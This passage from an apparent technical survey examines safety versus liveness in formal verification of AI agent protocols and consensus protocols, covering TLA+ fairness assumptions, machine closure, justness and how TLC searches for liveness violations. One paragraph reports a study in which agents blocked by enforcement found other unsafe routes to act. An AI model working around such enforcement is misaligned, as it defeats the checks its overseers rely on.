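The way the field defines its task also encourages researchers to leave out liveness. Dantas and colleagues define verification as checking whether a finite plan satisfies a "safety property", and allow any temporal formula to be one. On a finite plan, "eventually" can only mean "before the plan ends", so any violation is detectable by the last step and the distinction between safety and liveness disappears. This is fine for a plan of eight tool calls, but not for a host or server that has to keep answering requests.

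### Consensus protocols as a comparison

Researchers have been verifying consensus protocols for much longer than AI agent protocols. Consensus protocols let a group of computers agree, for instance on the next entry in a shared ledger, even if some of them crash or send false messages. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich, 2026) found that only about 30% of the works it surveyed address liveness, even though a ledger that never accepts another entry is useless.

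Their survey arranges the works in a matrix that lists the properties verified for each protocol and the tools and type of model used. A selection from it follows.

| Protocol | Verified | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Raft | safety | Rocq |
| Paxos variants | safety, liveness | SPIN, Isabelle/HOL |
| HotStuff | safety | Ivy, TLAPS, TLC |
| Tendermint | safety, liveness | TLC, Apalache |
| Red Belly | safety, liveness | ByMC |
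| Stellar | safety, liveness | UPPAAL, Ivy, Isabelle/HOL |
| DAG-Rider, Hashgraph, Aleph, BullShark | safety | TLAPS |

Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and TLAPS check proofs that people write, while SPIN and TLC search through states. The other tools fall between these two approaches or specialise in timing or voting thresholds. The choice of tool does not determine which properties get verified, since TLC appears in rows both with and without liveness.

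Even the 30% figure may be too high. For Casper, a protocol that finalizes blockchain blocks, researchers proved "plausible liveness", which means that from any reachable state there is *some* continuation in which the protocol finalizes more blocks. This has the form of AG EF(reply) from the previous section, since it establishes only that progress remains possible. Bondarev and colleagues discuss it under liveness, but they too describe it as a recoverability property rather than a full liveness theorem.

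No survey gives a comparable percentage for agent protocols, and the literature on them is too young for a percentage to mean much. Some of this work does go beyond safety. Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, check that an agent's plan eventually isolates a compromised host, but their check covers one agent's plan, not an exchange between parties who may fail to reply.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

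Most verification stops at safety partly because, as described earlier, one-step induction is enough to prove an invariant but not liveness. Searching for a safety violation is also simpler, because TLC can stop at the first bad state. Each of AgentThread's failed checks took less than five minutes.

Safety counterexamples are also easier to use, because they are finite. AgentThread can replay one against an SDK and check the invariant after each step. A liveness counterexample is usually a lasso, a run that ends in a cycle repeated forever, so no test can replay all of it. A test that repeats the cycle a thousand times shows only a long wait, and a maintainer can reply that the answer would have come on the next round. Zheng and colleagues note that security programmes expect reproducible proofs of concept, which gives researchers a practical reason to look for safety bugs.

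A more serious obstacle is that liveness depends on things outside the protocol. Bondarev and colleagues list timeouts, message delivery, fair scheduling and, for some protocols, random choices. Consensus protocols can't avoid this dependence, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. Proofs of liveness therefore usually assume that the network behaves well enough from some point on. Proofs of safety can omit this assumption. For Algorand, another blockchain protocol, researchers proved that no two different blocks can be certified in the same round even if an adversary has full control of message delivery.

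A model made for safety is often useless for liveness. Safety analyses commonly let a timeout happen at any moment, which covers every real timing and many impossible ones. For liveness, it matters whether the timeout leaves enough time for the message to arrive. The proofs for DAG-Rider and its relatives use only the part of the definition of reliable broadcast that rules out duplicated and invented messages. They omit the parts that guarantee delivery, since only a liveness proof would use them. Adding liveness later would mean rebuilding the model of the network as well as writing another formula.

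Agent protocols also involve a language model. Sterling's theorem can allow the model to produce any output, because the meta-agent filters the result. A liveness theorem that allowed any output would be false, since the model might never produce an acceptable proposal. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the model behaves, and the protocol's documents give no basis for one.

### How much the tools explain

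Tools for verifying liveness lag behind those for safety. Veil, a recent framework for verifying distributed systems in the Lean proof assistant, had no native support for liveness in March 2026, according to a survey by Bondarev and colleagues. The survey also describes work on Tendermint Fastsync, a protocol by which a computer catches up with a blockchain. TLC found a run that violated termination, exposing a real flaw, but on larger configurations it did not finish the more complex liveness checks within its 24-hour limit. Safety checks can also be too large for TLC. The consensus protocol TetraBFT had too many states for it to complete one, even for a configuration of only four computers.

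This explanation doesn't fit the agent studies very well. AgentThread uses TLC, which has always been able to check liveness. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses TLC. It has a language model write coordination protocols for groups of agents and repair them using TLC's counterexamples. All 48 of its final models took less than a minute to check for safety. Liveness checks would take longer, but many would probably be feasible on models this small. The specifications already include weak fairness, because their notation inserts it for each agent. This has no effect on the results, since *TraceFix* checks only safety.

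Liveness proofs are also becoming easier to produce. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translates TLA+ specifications into Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and uses language models to write the proofs. The resulting machine-checked proofs cover both safety and liveness properties. The pipeline proved 3,094 of the 5,160 usable problems from a mechanical translator. It also proved 492 of 500 sampled problems from a second translator, which uses a language model, but that sample came from problems already proved in the first form.

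Even when proofs take little effort, the person who writes the specification still has the harder job of choosing its assumptions. The second translator classified 2,851 of 16,459 claims as unprovable. Strelbytska and colleagues explain that some claims in TLA+ specifications are false, but that more often their truth depends on assumptions that the specification doesn't state. A prover cannot determine whether it is reasonable to assume that a tool server always comes back.

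### Security and the forbidden action

Much of the formal work on agent protocols comes from security research, which tends to ask what an attacker must not be able to do. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of risks in MCP, define its security side as "unauthorized access or modification". Both can be stated as bad events. (Their word for unintended harm, "safety", has nothing to do with Lamport's sense of the term.)

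But security also covers availability, and Gaire and colleagues list threats to it, including denial of service and runaway loops that call tools repeatedly. A server flooded with requests by an attacker breaks no access rule, but it stops answering. None of AgentThread's eleven requirements would catch this.

The usual attacker model makes it convenient to leave out liveness. Zheng and Zhang start from the Dolev–Yao adversary, which controls the network and can intercept, alter, replay and insert messages. Because this adversary can intercept every message, no protocol can guarantee that a reply will arrive. Safety claims can still be true against it, but claiming liveness requires limiting what the adversary does and justifying that limit.

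### The reviewer who never approves

Xia and colleagues give a different kind of reason, arguing that liveness is the wrong requirement for many agent protocols. These protocols often contain loops that may legitimately run forever. In their example, a reviewer may keep rejecting drafts. Requiring guaranteed termination, they write, "would reject correct protocols".

A small model shows how much this argument covers. A draft is in one of four states: drafting, submitted, approved or published. Submit moves it from drafting to submitted. Reject returns a submitted draft to drafting, and Approve moves it to approved. Publish moves it from approved to published.

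The property "the draft is eventually published" fails because the draft can alternate between drafting and submitted forever. Weak fairness for all four actions does not exclude this, since each rejection disables Approve. Strong fairness for Approve does, because Approve is enabled infinitely often. But this assumes that the reviewer must eventually approve, and Xia and colleagues are right that such an assumption defeats the purpose of review.

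Termination is not the only liveness property, however. Two others fit the purpose of the protocol better:

- *every submission gets a verdict*: submitted ↝ (drafting or approved)
- *approved drafts appear*: approved ↝ published

The reviewer who rejects everything satisfies both properties, because every submission gets a verdict and there are no approved drafts to publish. The next table compares that run with two in which something has gone wrong.

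| Run | Eventually published | Every submission gets a verdict | Approved drafts appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects every draft | false | true | true |
| Reviewer never opens the draft | false | false | true |
| Reviewer approves, nobody publishes | false | true | false |

The conditional properties can distinguish a strict reviewer from a broken protocol, but unconditional termination cannot, because it is false in all three. To prove the conditional properties, it is enough to assume that the reviewer does not delay a verdict forever and that the publisher does not delay publishing forever. Neither assumption restricts what the verdict will be. If the reviewer is a person or another company's agent, even an eventual verdict may be too much to assume, and the requirement should then accept a declared failure in place of a verdict.

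A limit of five review rounds would make termination provable here, much as a limit on retries helped with TL1. But the people who run the review process should decide whether to have such a limit, and a verifier should not have to invent one to prove a liveness property.

Xia and colleagues also argue that deadlock freedom already covers the most dangerous failures, states in which no agent can act. But this check is weaker when a protocol can legitimately loop forever. Suppose two authors each have their own reviewer, and the first reviewer's program exits with a draft still unread. The first author now waits forever. If the second pair can keep exchanging drafts, some step is always possible, and TLC reports no deadlock. TraceFix also checks that no messages are left over, but only once all agents have finished, which never happens in this run. TraceFix does list livelock and starvation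 as failures that the deadlock check misses. Checking the property *every submission gets a verdict* would catch the failure in this example.

So the argument justifies leaving out only one liveness property, and the loops that motivate the argument make the remaining properties more necessary.

### When a safety result is enough

A safety result is very useful on its own. If a check fails, it gives a specific sequence of steps that leads to a bad state, and tests of real software confirmed 12 of the problems AgentThread found this way. If a check passes, the result holds for every order of steps in the model, however long any step takes. Unlike most liveness results, it doesn't depend on the network recovering or the other party cooperating.

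AgentThread's passes cover runs of up to 12 operations with a few sessions, tools and agents, and Zheng and colleagues say they are not proofs for unbounded systems. Sterling's theorem has no such bound, but it concerns a mathematical description of the architecture rather than the running code. If someone writes an invariant that doesn't capture the real policy, the meta-agent will enforce the wrong rule.

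Safety alone is enough when doing nothing is an acceptable outcome. With a spending cap, for example, if the agent buys nothing, its user will notice and can place the order by hand, but an overspent budget may be impossible to recover. The same goes for deleting files or sending confidential data. Safety is also enough when the progress requirement has a deadline, because a tool that checks only invariants can verify that the deadline is met, provided the model counts the steps.

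Preventing unsafe actions does not ensure that agents do useful work. In a study by Dantas and colleagues of agents that carry out transactions for customers, enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a safety breach. The agents found other unsafe routes, so the low completion rate reflects safety breaches as well as stalled tasks. The study has not yet been replicated, and it tested running agents rather than proofs. But a proof that certain actions never occur also leaves open whether agents will complete their tasks.

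Safety properties are not enough when preventing harm requires someone or something to act. A stolen credential stays dangerous until somebody revokes it. A command to stop an agent is useless if the agent never processes it, and an alarm has to reach the person who can respond. In these cases, a system can cause harm by waiting without ever violating an invariant that forbids only wrong actions.

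## Stating fairness assumptions

Proving *waiting leads to done* requires adding fairness assumptions to `Spec`. In TLA+, these take two standard forms, weak and strong. Their definitions have to account for steps in which nothing changes.

### Stuttering

The formula `[][Next]_vars` permits stuttering steps, which leave every variable in `vars` unchanged. These steps allow `Spec` to describe one part of a larger system. If a second host asks its own question, `host`, `link` and `asked` keep their values, and the first host's behaviour should still satisfy `Spec`. But `Spec` also allows everything to stop. Wayne, in *Weak and Strong Fairness*, specifies a clock that starts at 12 and whose only action advances the hour. The specification allows the clock to stop at 14 and never reach 15, because the hour stays unchanged if the clock is destroyed, crashes or is delayed forever.

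Stuttering would also make some fairness assumptions trivial to satisfy. If the host had an action Check that reads the link and changes no variable, any stuttering step would count as a Check step, so stuttering alone would satisfy a requirement that Check happen. TLA+ avoids this by counting only steps that change something. `<<A>>_v` means a step of action A that changes v, where v is usually the tuple of all variables, and `ENABLED <<A>>_v` is true in states where such a step is possible.

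### Weak and strong fairness

The definitions combine the two temporal operators. ◇□P means that P is true in every state from some point on, and □◇P means that P is true infinitely often.

| Fairness of A | In words | Formula | TLA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | If A is always enabled from some point on, it occurs infinitely often | ◇□(ENABLED ⟨A⟩ᵥ) ⇒ □◇⟨A⟩ᵥ | `WF_v(A)` |
| Strong | If A is enabled infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often | □◇(ENABLED ⟨A⟩ᵥ) ⇒ □◇⟨A⟩ᵥ | `SF_v(A)` |

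Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an action that is always enabled is also enabled infinitely often.

Weak or strong fairness can be assumed for Answer even though Answer can happen only once and the definitions use the phrase "infinitely often". *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) lists several equivalent definitions, one of which is easier to apply here. Under that definition, after any finite beginning of the behaviour is removed, A must occur somewhere in the remainder if it is enabled in every remaining state (for weak fairness) or in infinitely many of them (for strong fairness). Once the host is done, Answer is never enabled again, so neither assumption requires a second answer.

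Practical Alloy's *Safety, liveness, and fairness*, a tutorial for another specification language, describes a third form, unconditional fairness, which requires □◇A whether or not A is enabled. The tutorial's example is a file-sharing application that must keep emptying its trash. If the trash can be emptied only when it contains something, unconditional fairness requires users to keep uploading and deleting files forever. In the running example, no behaviour satisfies unconditional fairness of Answer, because Answer cannot happen twice.

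### The running example, case by case

The property to prove is still *waiting leads to done*.

| Fairness assumed | Runs in which the host still waits forever |
|---|---|
| None | The link stays up and nothing happens, among others |
| Weak for Restore | The link stays up and nothing happens, or it keeps going down and up |
| Weak for Answer | The link goes down and stays down, or it keeps going down and up |
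| Weak for Answer and Restore | The link keeps going down and up |
| Strong for Answer | The link goes down and stays down |
| Strong for Answer, weak for Restore | None |

Weak fairness of Answer excludes only the run in which the link stays up and Answer never happens. If the link stays down, Answer is disabled and the assumption requires nothing. If the link keeps going up and down, Cut can disable Answer each time before it happens, so Answer is never continuously enabled. Wayne's example of a worker has the same structure: a job can succeed or fail, and a failed job is retried from the start. Weak fairness of success and retry still allows the job to fail forever, because each failure disables success.

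Strong fairness of Answer does exclude flapping, since Answer is enabled every time the link comes back. It does not exclude a permanent cut, after which Answer is never enabled again. That requires an assumption about Restore, and weak fairness is enough, because only Restore can bring the link back and it therefore stays enabled until it happens. In TLA+, where `~>` means "leads to", the specification and the property are:

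```
FairSpec == Spec /\ SF_vars(Answer) /\ WF_vars(Restore)
Live     == (host = "waiting") ~> (host = "done")
```

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some behaviour of `FairSpec` the host is waiting and is never done afterwards. Answer is the only action that takes the host out of waiting, so the host waits forever. There are two cases:

- The link is up infinitely often. Then Answer is enabled infinitely often, and by strong fairness it occurs. The host is then done, which is a contradiction.
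- The link is up only finitely often. Then from some point on it is always down and Restore is always enabled. By weak fairness Restore occurs and the link is up again, which is a contradiction.

The proof makes no fairness assumptions about Ask or Cut. Fairness of Ask would force every idle host to ask a question eventually, and fairness of Cut would force the link to fail, which a protocol should not depend on.

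Assuming strong fairness of Answer means assuming that a link that keeps coming back will eventually stay up long enough for the server to answer. The model treats an answer as one instantaneous step, which is possible whenever the link is up. If a real server needs three seconds and the link never stays up for more than one, the host never gets its answer, however often the link comes back. Strong fairness can also take a lot of resources to implement. Wayne notes that Microsoft's thread scheduler does not provide it, but makes progress for each thread very probable.

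Weak fairness would be enough if the link could fail only a limited number of times. A proof rule by Manna and Pnueli shows why. Bargmann and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)*, recently extended it to programs on processors where one thread's writes may reach other threads late. To prove that P leads to Q, the rule divides the situations before Q into several conditions. Each condition gets a rank, which cannot decrease forever, and a helpful action, which is assumed to be weakly fair. Four things then have to be shown:

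1. P implies Q or one of the conditions.
2. Every step either lowers the rank or leaves both the condition and the rank unchanged.
3. The helpful action always lowers the rank.
4. The helpful action is enabled whenever its condition holds.

In the example, while the host waits, the helpful action is Answer when the link is up and Restore when it is down. Without a limit on failures, Cut and Restore can alternate forever. The rank would have to fall at every step, which is impossible, so the rule cannot apply. Suppose instead that only *n* more cuts are possible. Let *d* be 1 when the link is down and 0 when it is up, compare the pairs (*n*, *d*) first by *n* and then by *d*, and give the done state the lowest rank. Cut lowers *n*, Restore lowers *d*, and Answer reaches the goal, so weak fairness of Answer and Restore proves the property.

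### Fairness for processes, actions and the whole protocol

A fairness assumption can cover a single action or a group of actions, the largest being `Next`, the whole next-step relation. In *How is this successful?*, Stephan Merz (2021) explained to a TLA+ user that `WF_vars(Next)` means that as long as some step that changes something is possible, some such step will happen. In the running example, Cut and Restore alone can satisfy this forever. Strengthening the assumption to `SF_vars(Next)` makes no difference, because `Next` is enabled in every reachable state. Another user made the same change in *How does Fairness relate to the State Graph*, and the termination check still failed on a loop of two counting steps.

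A smaller group contains all the steps of one process. Van Glabbeek and Höfner classify twelve notions of fairness, which combine weak and strong fairness with six ways of grouping steps. In one of their examples, a process can repeat step *a* forever or take step *b* and stop. Fairness towards the process does not guarantee *b*, because *a* also counts as a step of the process. Similarly, a tool server might be able to send either an answer or a progress report, with each report increasing a counter. Even strong fairness for the server allows it to send only reports, but strong fairness for Answer does not.

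The notation that Xia and colleagues use for their models adds a weak fairness assumption for each agent. If an agent always has just one possible step, this assumption is equivalent to weak fairness for each of its actions. But it does not guarantee that an agent able to choose between continuing a loop and leaving it will ever leave.

An action can also be too large a group when it serves several participants. With two hosts, Answer becomes Answer(*h*), which answers host *h*. Strong fairness for "some host is answered" allows the server to answer the second host forever while the first one starves. The assumption has to be stated separately for each host:

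```
\A h \in Hosts : SF_vars(Answer(h))
```

### Machine closure

A fairness assumption should rule out only infinite behaviours and leave every finite run possible. Otherwise it changes what the protocol is allowed to do. Formally, a safety property S and a liveness property L are *machine closed* if every finite run that satisfies S can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies both S and L. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) argues that fairness in general means machine closure. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this property by its older name, *feasibility*, and reject any notion of fairness that lacks it.

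Fairness assumptions do not change which safety properties a protocol satisfies, because of machine closure. If the protocol without fairness can violate a safety property, the violation appears in some finite run. By machine closure, that run has a fair continuation, so the protocol with fairness can violate the property too. Fairness also cannot create a violation, because it only removes behaviours.

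A small mistake in the running example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the modeller defines Restore and assumes weak fairness for it, but forgets to include it in `Next`:

```
Next     == Ask \/ Answer \/ Cut
FairSpec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Answer) /\ WF_vars(Restore)
```

Once the link goes down, Restore is enabled in every later state, but `Next` never allows it to happen. Every behaviour that contains a Cut therefore violates the fairness assumption, and `FairSpec` excludes it, leaving only behaviours in which the link never fails. *Waiting leads to done* is true of `FairSpec`, although in the protocol described by `Next` a single Cut can leave the host waiting forever.

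The model checker TLC gives no warning of this. In *About machine-closed Fairness Property* (2021), a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list, Merz explains that TLC does not check machine closure and ignores fairness when it checks invariants. The specification under discussion lets *x* start at 0 and increase only by 1, but assumes weak fairness for an action that increases it by 2. No behaviour satisfies both the transition rule and the fairness assumption, so logically every invariant holds, yet TLC reported that *x* < 100 was violated. For the mistaken protocol above, TLC would accept the liveness property and still find the states in which the link is down.

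The mistake is easy to avoid in a single file, because any combination of weak and strong fairness is machine closed if it covers only subactions of `Next`, meaning actions whose steps `Next` also allows. Lamport's proof for one such action A shows how to continue any finite run. The continuation takes A whenever it is enabled, takes any other possible step when it is not, and stutters when no step is possible. If A is enabled infinitely often, it also happens infinitely often, so the continuation satisfies strong fairness. With several actions, the construction has to give each of them a turn.

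Machine closure is harder to guarantee when a specification combines several modules that share variables, because an action in one module may no longer be a subaction of the combined `Next`. In *Guarantee machine closure with this one weird trick*, Wayne (2023) describes finding this on a contract project. A model that joins an MCP host to an A2A agent could have the same problem.

Practical Alloy recommends keeping fairness out of the basic model and adding it only for liveness checks, partly because fairness slows down safety checks. Keeping `Spec` and `FairSpec` separate does the same in TLA+ and makes clear which results depend on the fairness assumptions.

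### Progress and justness

Machine closure does not make a fairness assumption plausible, and *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* argues that most fairness assumptions are implausible. In van Glabbeek's example, Bart wants a beer at a crowded bar with no queue. He could be served at any moment, but someone else always is. Fairness excludes this run, although real customers do go unserved. He also describes a wireless network in which connections can appear and disappear at any time. With a strong enough fairness assumption, one can prove that every packet arrives, even without the usual conditions that a route exists and lasts until delivery. Such a result has little to do with real networks, and a fairness assumption about the link in the running example could mislead in the same way.

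He proposes two weaker assumptions. Both apply to *non-blocking* steps, which the environment cannot prevent.

- Progress: if a non-blocking step is possible, the system eventually takes some step.
- Justness: if a non-blocking step is possible, at least one of the components involved in it eventually takes part in some step.

Suppose Cataline has a croissant to eat in Paris while Alice makes endless phone calls in London. Progress does not guarantee that Cataline eats the croissant, because Alice's calls also count as steps. Justness guarantees that she eats it, because she is the only component involved in eating it and Alice's calls do not involve her.

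Two small programs, both starting with *x* and *y* at 0, illustrate the difference between justness and fairness. In program P, one process sets *x* to 1 while a second, independent process increases *y* forever. Program Q is a single loop that in each round either increases *y* or, if *x* is still 0, sets *x* to 1. In the table below, "full fairness" means the strongest possible fairness assumption.

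| Assumption | P: *x* becomes 1 | Q: *x* becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fairness | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Justness | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Progress only | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

In P, the second process cannot interfere with the first. In Q, the loop may increase *y* every time. Yet both programs can be drawn as the same graph of states and steps. So whether a run is just depends on which components take part in each step, which the graph alone does not show.

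In the running example, an answer involves the host, the server and the link. A link that keeps going down and up takes part in a step each time, so the flapping run is just. When the link is down, its only possible step is Restore, so justness requires Restore provided that the environment cannot block it, which depends on who controls the link. Under that condition, justness can replace weak fairness of Restore, but *waiting leads to done* still needs an extra assumption about Answer.

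Van Glabbeek recommends assuming justness for the whole system and adding fairness assumptions locally where a specific reason supports them. TLA+ specifications already state fairness action by action, so following this advice mostly means justifying each fairness formula. *Justness* proves that justness is machine closed whenever each state enables only countably many non-blocking steps, so it is safe to add to a finite model. In his own work on a routing protocol for wireless networks, van Glabbeek needed local assumptions stronger than weak fairness but weaker than strong fairness.

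Ordinary fairness has a good defence for protocols that retry. The alternating bit protocol resends a message until an acknowledgement arrives. If the channel may lose every message, no such protocol can be correct, and a verifier cannot distinguish an error in the protocol's logic from a dead channel. Van Glabbeek accepts fairness here. He is less convinced by a more general argument from probability. If each attempt succeeds with the same positive probability, then with probability 1 some attempt eventually succeeds. On this argument, we should be able to assume success in any model that includes the possibility of it.

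Van Glabbeek first replies that the probability of success may shrink with each attempt. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. Success is possible every time, but the probability of failing every time is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. A referee objected that a system whose odds change enters a new state after each attempt, so a finite model with fixed states should not represent it. Van Glabbeek answers that a choice in a model often stands for an influence that the modeller has left out or does not understand, and that this influence may always favour the same option.

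The referee's point holds for a mechanism whose probabilities are known, such as a random delay before resending. Most people who verify an agent protocol don't know that much about another company's server, so van Glabbeek's default is safer for them. Assuming strong fairness of Answer requires evidence about how long the link stays up and how quickly the server replies.

### The choices of a language model

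A protocol model can treat a language model's output as a nondeterministic choice, which allows every possible output and assigns no probabilities. A safety proof then covers all outputs, as Sterling's does, but a liveness proof may need an assumption about which outputs eventually occur.

If the reviewer in the review protocol from the previous section is a language model, assuming strong fairness of Approve means assuming that the model eventually approves. This is an assumption about the model's judgement, and fair task scheduling by the host does not support it.

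Grouping the two branches avoids the problem:

```
WF_vars(Approve \/ Reject)
```

Weak fairness is enough because a submitted draft stays submitted until the verdict comes. Even this assumption could be false, for example if the model's provider is offline.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims liveness without stating a fairness assumption. It treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. One of its 23 formula templates is □(mcp_request → ◇mcp_response), which Fang describes as a liveness guarantee that prevents requests from hanging. The definition of the agent includes states, events and transitions but no fairness condition. If the formal model allows the server never to respond, the formula is false. An assumption about the language model would not make it true, because the response comes from the server.

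Fang's experiments apply the templates to recorded runs from 15 scenarios rather than checking the formula on all possible behaviours. The reported accuracy of 86.67% measures how well the best version detects violations in those runs. Checking whether each request in a recorded run got a response before the recording ended requires no fairness assumption, but the result guarantees nothing about other runs. The settings include a limit of 50 steps for an MCP response, which turns the requirement into a safety property. The scenarios are 8 to 42 steps long, so if both figures count the same kind of step, the limit cannot expire in any of them.

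A probabilistic assumption about the language model is more informative than a fairness assumption, and it can be tested. Suppose the reviewer approves each submission with probability *p*, independently of earlier rounds. Then the expected number of rounds until approval is 1/*p*, and the chance of no approval in *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Approval probability per round | Expected rounds | Chance of no approval in 20 rounds |
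|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 12% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 82% |

In every row, approval eventually happens with probability 1, so "eventually approved" does not distinguish a reviewer who needs two rounds on average from one who needs a hundred. The numbers show this difference and can help in choosing how many rounds to allow. With *p* = 0.2, for example, the chance of no approval first falls below 1% after 21 rounds.

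The weakest assumption in this calculation is that rounds are independent. A language model that has rejected a draft will often reject a slightly revised version for the same reason. Suppose the model approves half of all drafts with probability 0.4 per round and never approves the other half. The average approval rate in the first round is still 0.2, but the chance of no approval in 20 rounds is now about 50% rather than 1.2%. Because the first-round rate is the same in both cases, the test has to follow individual drafts through repeated rounds. An attacker who influences the drafts can also change the odds.

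*AgentGuard* (2025) estimates probabilities of this kind while an agent runs. It observes the agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into steps between states, and builds a Markov decision process, which models choices and the probabilities of their outcomes. It updates this model as more observations arrive. A probabilistic model checker then calculates, for example, how likely the agent is to fail within given limits. In the review protocol, the states would have to record how often the reviewer has rejected a draft. Otherwise, the calculation would rely on the same independence assumption as the table.

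## Running a liveness check and reading the result

A liveness check looks for a behaviour that meets the fairness assumptions but never makes the required progress. Such a behaviour is infinite, so the checker cannot go through it state by state. Instead, it looks for a repeating cycle, because if a model with finitely many states has any violating behaviour, it has one that ends in such a cycle.

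### From the property to a cycle

For *waiting leads to done*, the search has four steps.

1. Negate the property. The negation is ◇(waiting ∧ □¬done), which means that at some moment the host is waiting and from then on it is never done.
2. Turn the negation into an automaton that reads a behaviour one state at a time. This automaton has two positions. In "watching" it accepts any state. Whenever the host is waiting, it may move to "stuck", where it can stay only while the host is not done. A behaviour violates the property exactly when the automaton can read it and remain in "stuck" forever.
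3. Combine the automaton with the state graph. Each node of the combined graph pairs a state of the protocol with a position of the automaton. All six reachable states pair with "watching", but only (waiting, up) and (waiting, down) pair with "stuck", so there are eight nodes.
4. Search for a reachable cycle that stays in "stuck" and meets every fairness condition. If there is none, the property holds in the model.

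The two "stuck" nodes allow three kinds of cycle:

| Cycle while the host waits | Weak fairness for Answer | Strong fairness for Answer | Weak fairness for Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link stays up | violated | violated | met |
| Link stays down | met | met | violated |
| Link goes down and up | met | violated | met |

With weak fairness for both actions, the flapping link meets every condition, and the checker reports this lasso:

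```
1   idle,    up
2   waiting, up      after Ask
3   waiting, down    after Cut
    back to 2        after Restore
```

With strong fairness for Answer and weak fairness for Restore, every row contains a violation, so no cycle is left and the property holds.

Larger graphs have too many cycles to list, so TLC searches for strongly connected components, which are sets of nodes with a path from each node to every other. TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC* describes how it finds them with Tarjan's algorithm. Every cycle lies inside one component, and a run can repeatedly visit every node and take every step in that component. To check weak fairness for an action, it is therefore enough to find a state in the component where the action is disabled or a step that takes the action. The component with the two "stuck" nodes passes this check for both Answer and Restore, because it contains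 (waiting, down), where Answer is disabled, and a Restore step.

Strong fairness is harder to check, because a component may contain a state where Answer is enabled and also a smaller cycle that avoids that state. The checker has to consider both the case where Answer occurs infinitely often and the case where it is enabled only finitely often. Strong fairness for each of ten hosts can give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Lamport's *Specifying Systems* (2002) notes that TLC prints a "relative complexity" before a liveness check, and that the check's running time is roughly proportional to this number.

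Model checkers differ in how they represent the negated property. SPIN uses Büchi automata, which accept or reject infinite sequences. Wischik, supervised by Lamport and Yuan Yu, developed a related construction called an action tableau, because the conventional tableau handles states but not the actions that can appear in TLA formulas.

A search for a bad state needs none of this, because TLC can test each state by itself. In the lasso above, no state is bad by itself, since (waiting, up) and (waiting, down) also occur in runs where the host gets its answer. If the search stops early, an invariant check has still ruled out violations within the depth it covered, but a liveness check has not shown that any request gets an answer. Garg, writing about hardware at NVIDIA in *Forward Progress Checks in Formal Verification*, advises engineers to treat every liveness check proved only up to a bound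 as a failure.

### Bounds that change the answer

TLC can only finish if the model has finitely many states, so people often impose a limit. Suppose the link in the running example numbers its connections, starting at 1, and Restore adds 1 each time. The numbers can grow forever, so the model has infinitely many states, although the host behaves exactly as before.

One way to make the model finite is to allow Restore only while the connection number is below 3. After the third connection fails, Restore is disabled and the link stays down. Weak fairness for Restore doesn't require it to occur while it is disabled, so TLC reports that the host can wait forever, even with strong fairness for Answer. This violation is false because, without the limit on connections, the link can always come back.

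Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, ran into this with a group-membership protocol he had already repaired once. In the new version, a computer that others wrongly report as dead refutes the report by increasing its own "generation" number. He capped this number at 2, so the computer could not refute a second false report, and TLC reported that the group might never agree. His advice is to limit disturbances and leave recovery unrestricted, so he capped the number of false reports instead.

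The property determines which actions count as recovery. Restarting a computer also increases its generation, and Vanlightly could safely limit restarts because the live computers can agree without the dead ones. If the property had required all computers to eventually run again, he would have had to limit crashes instead.

A state constraint also bounds the search, but it leaves the protocol's actions unchanged and tells TLC not to explore states beyond the limit. If TLC ignores connection numbers above 3, the flapping link no longer forms a cycle, because each Restore raises the number until the run leaves the explored region. The only infinite runs left inside that region end in stuttering, which violates fairness for Answer if the link is up and for Restore if it is down. TLC discards these runs, finds no fair violation and passes the property, even under the weak fairness assumptions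 for which it is false.

*Specifying Systems* has an even smaller example. A variable starts at 0 and repeatedly increases by 2, with weak fairness on the increase. It never equals 1, but under a state constraint TLC does not report a violation of "eventually the variable equals 1". Vanlightly found that the Toolbox, TLA+'s graphical interface, warns about combining a state constraint with a liveness check.

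The next table compares the possible limits. Its first row gives the correct answers for the protocol without a limit.

| Limit on connection numbers | Weak fairness for Answer and Restore | Strong for Answer, weak for Restore |
|---|---|---|
| None | fails | holds |
| Restore disabled at the limit | fails | fails (wrong) |
| State constraint | holds (wrong) | holds |
| Cut disabled at the limit | holds (wrong) | holds |

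The last row follows Vanlightly's advice and still gives one wrong answer. Limiting the number of cuts removes the false violation, but it also removes the runs that require strong fairness, in which the link keeps failing forever. A pass under this limit covers only runs with a finite number of failures. Leaving out the connection number is safest here, since the protocol never uses it and the six-state model gives both correct answers. Vanlightly could not do this because his protocol needs the generation number to decide which report is newer.

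### Symmetry and contradictory assumptions

Another way to shrink a model is to treat interchangeable agents as identical. If *n* agents follow the same rules, TLC can keep one state for each group of states that differ only in which agent does what, which reduces the search by a factor of up to *n*!. This reduction is sound for checking invariants when both the specification and the invariant are symmetric. *Specifying Systems* warns that when checking liveness, the reduction can hide errors, report errors that do not exist, or show a wrong counterexample for a real error.

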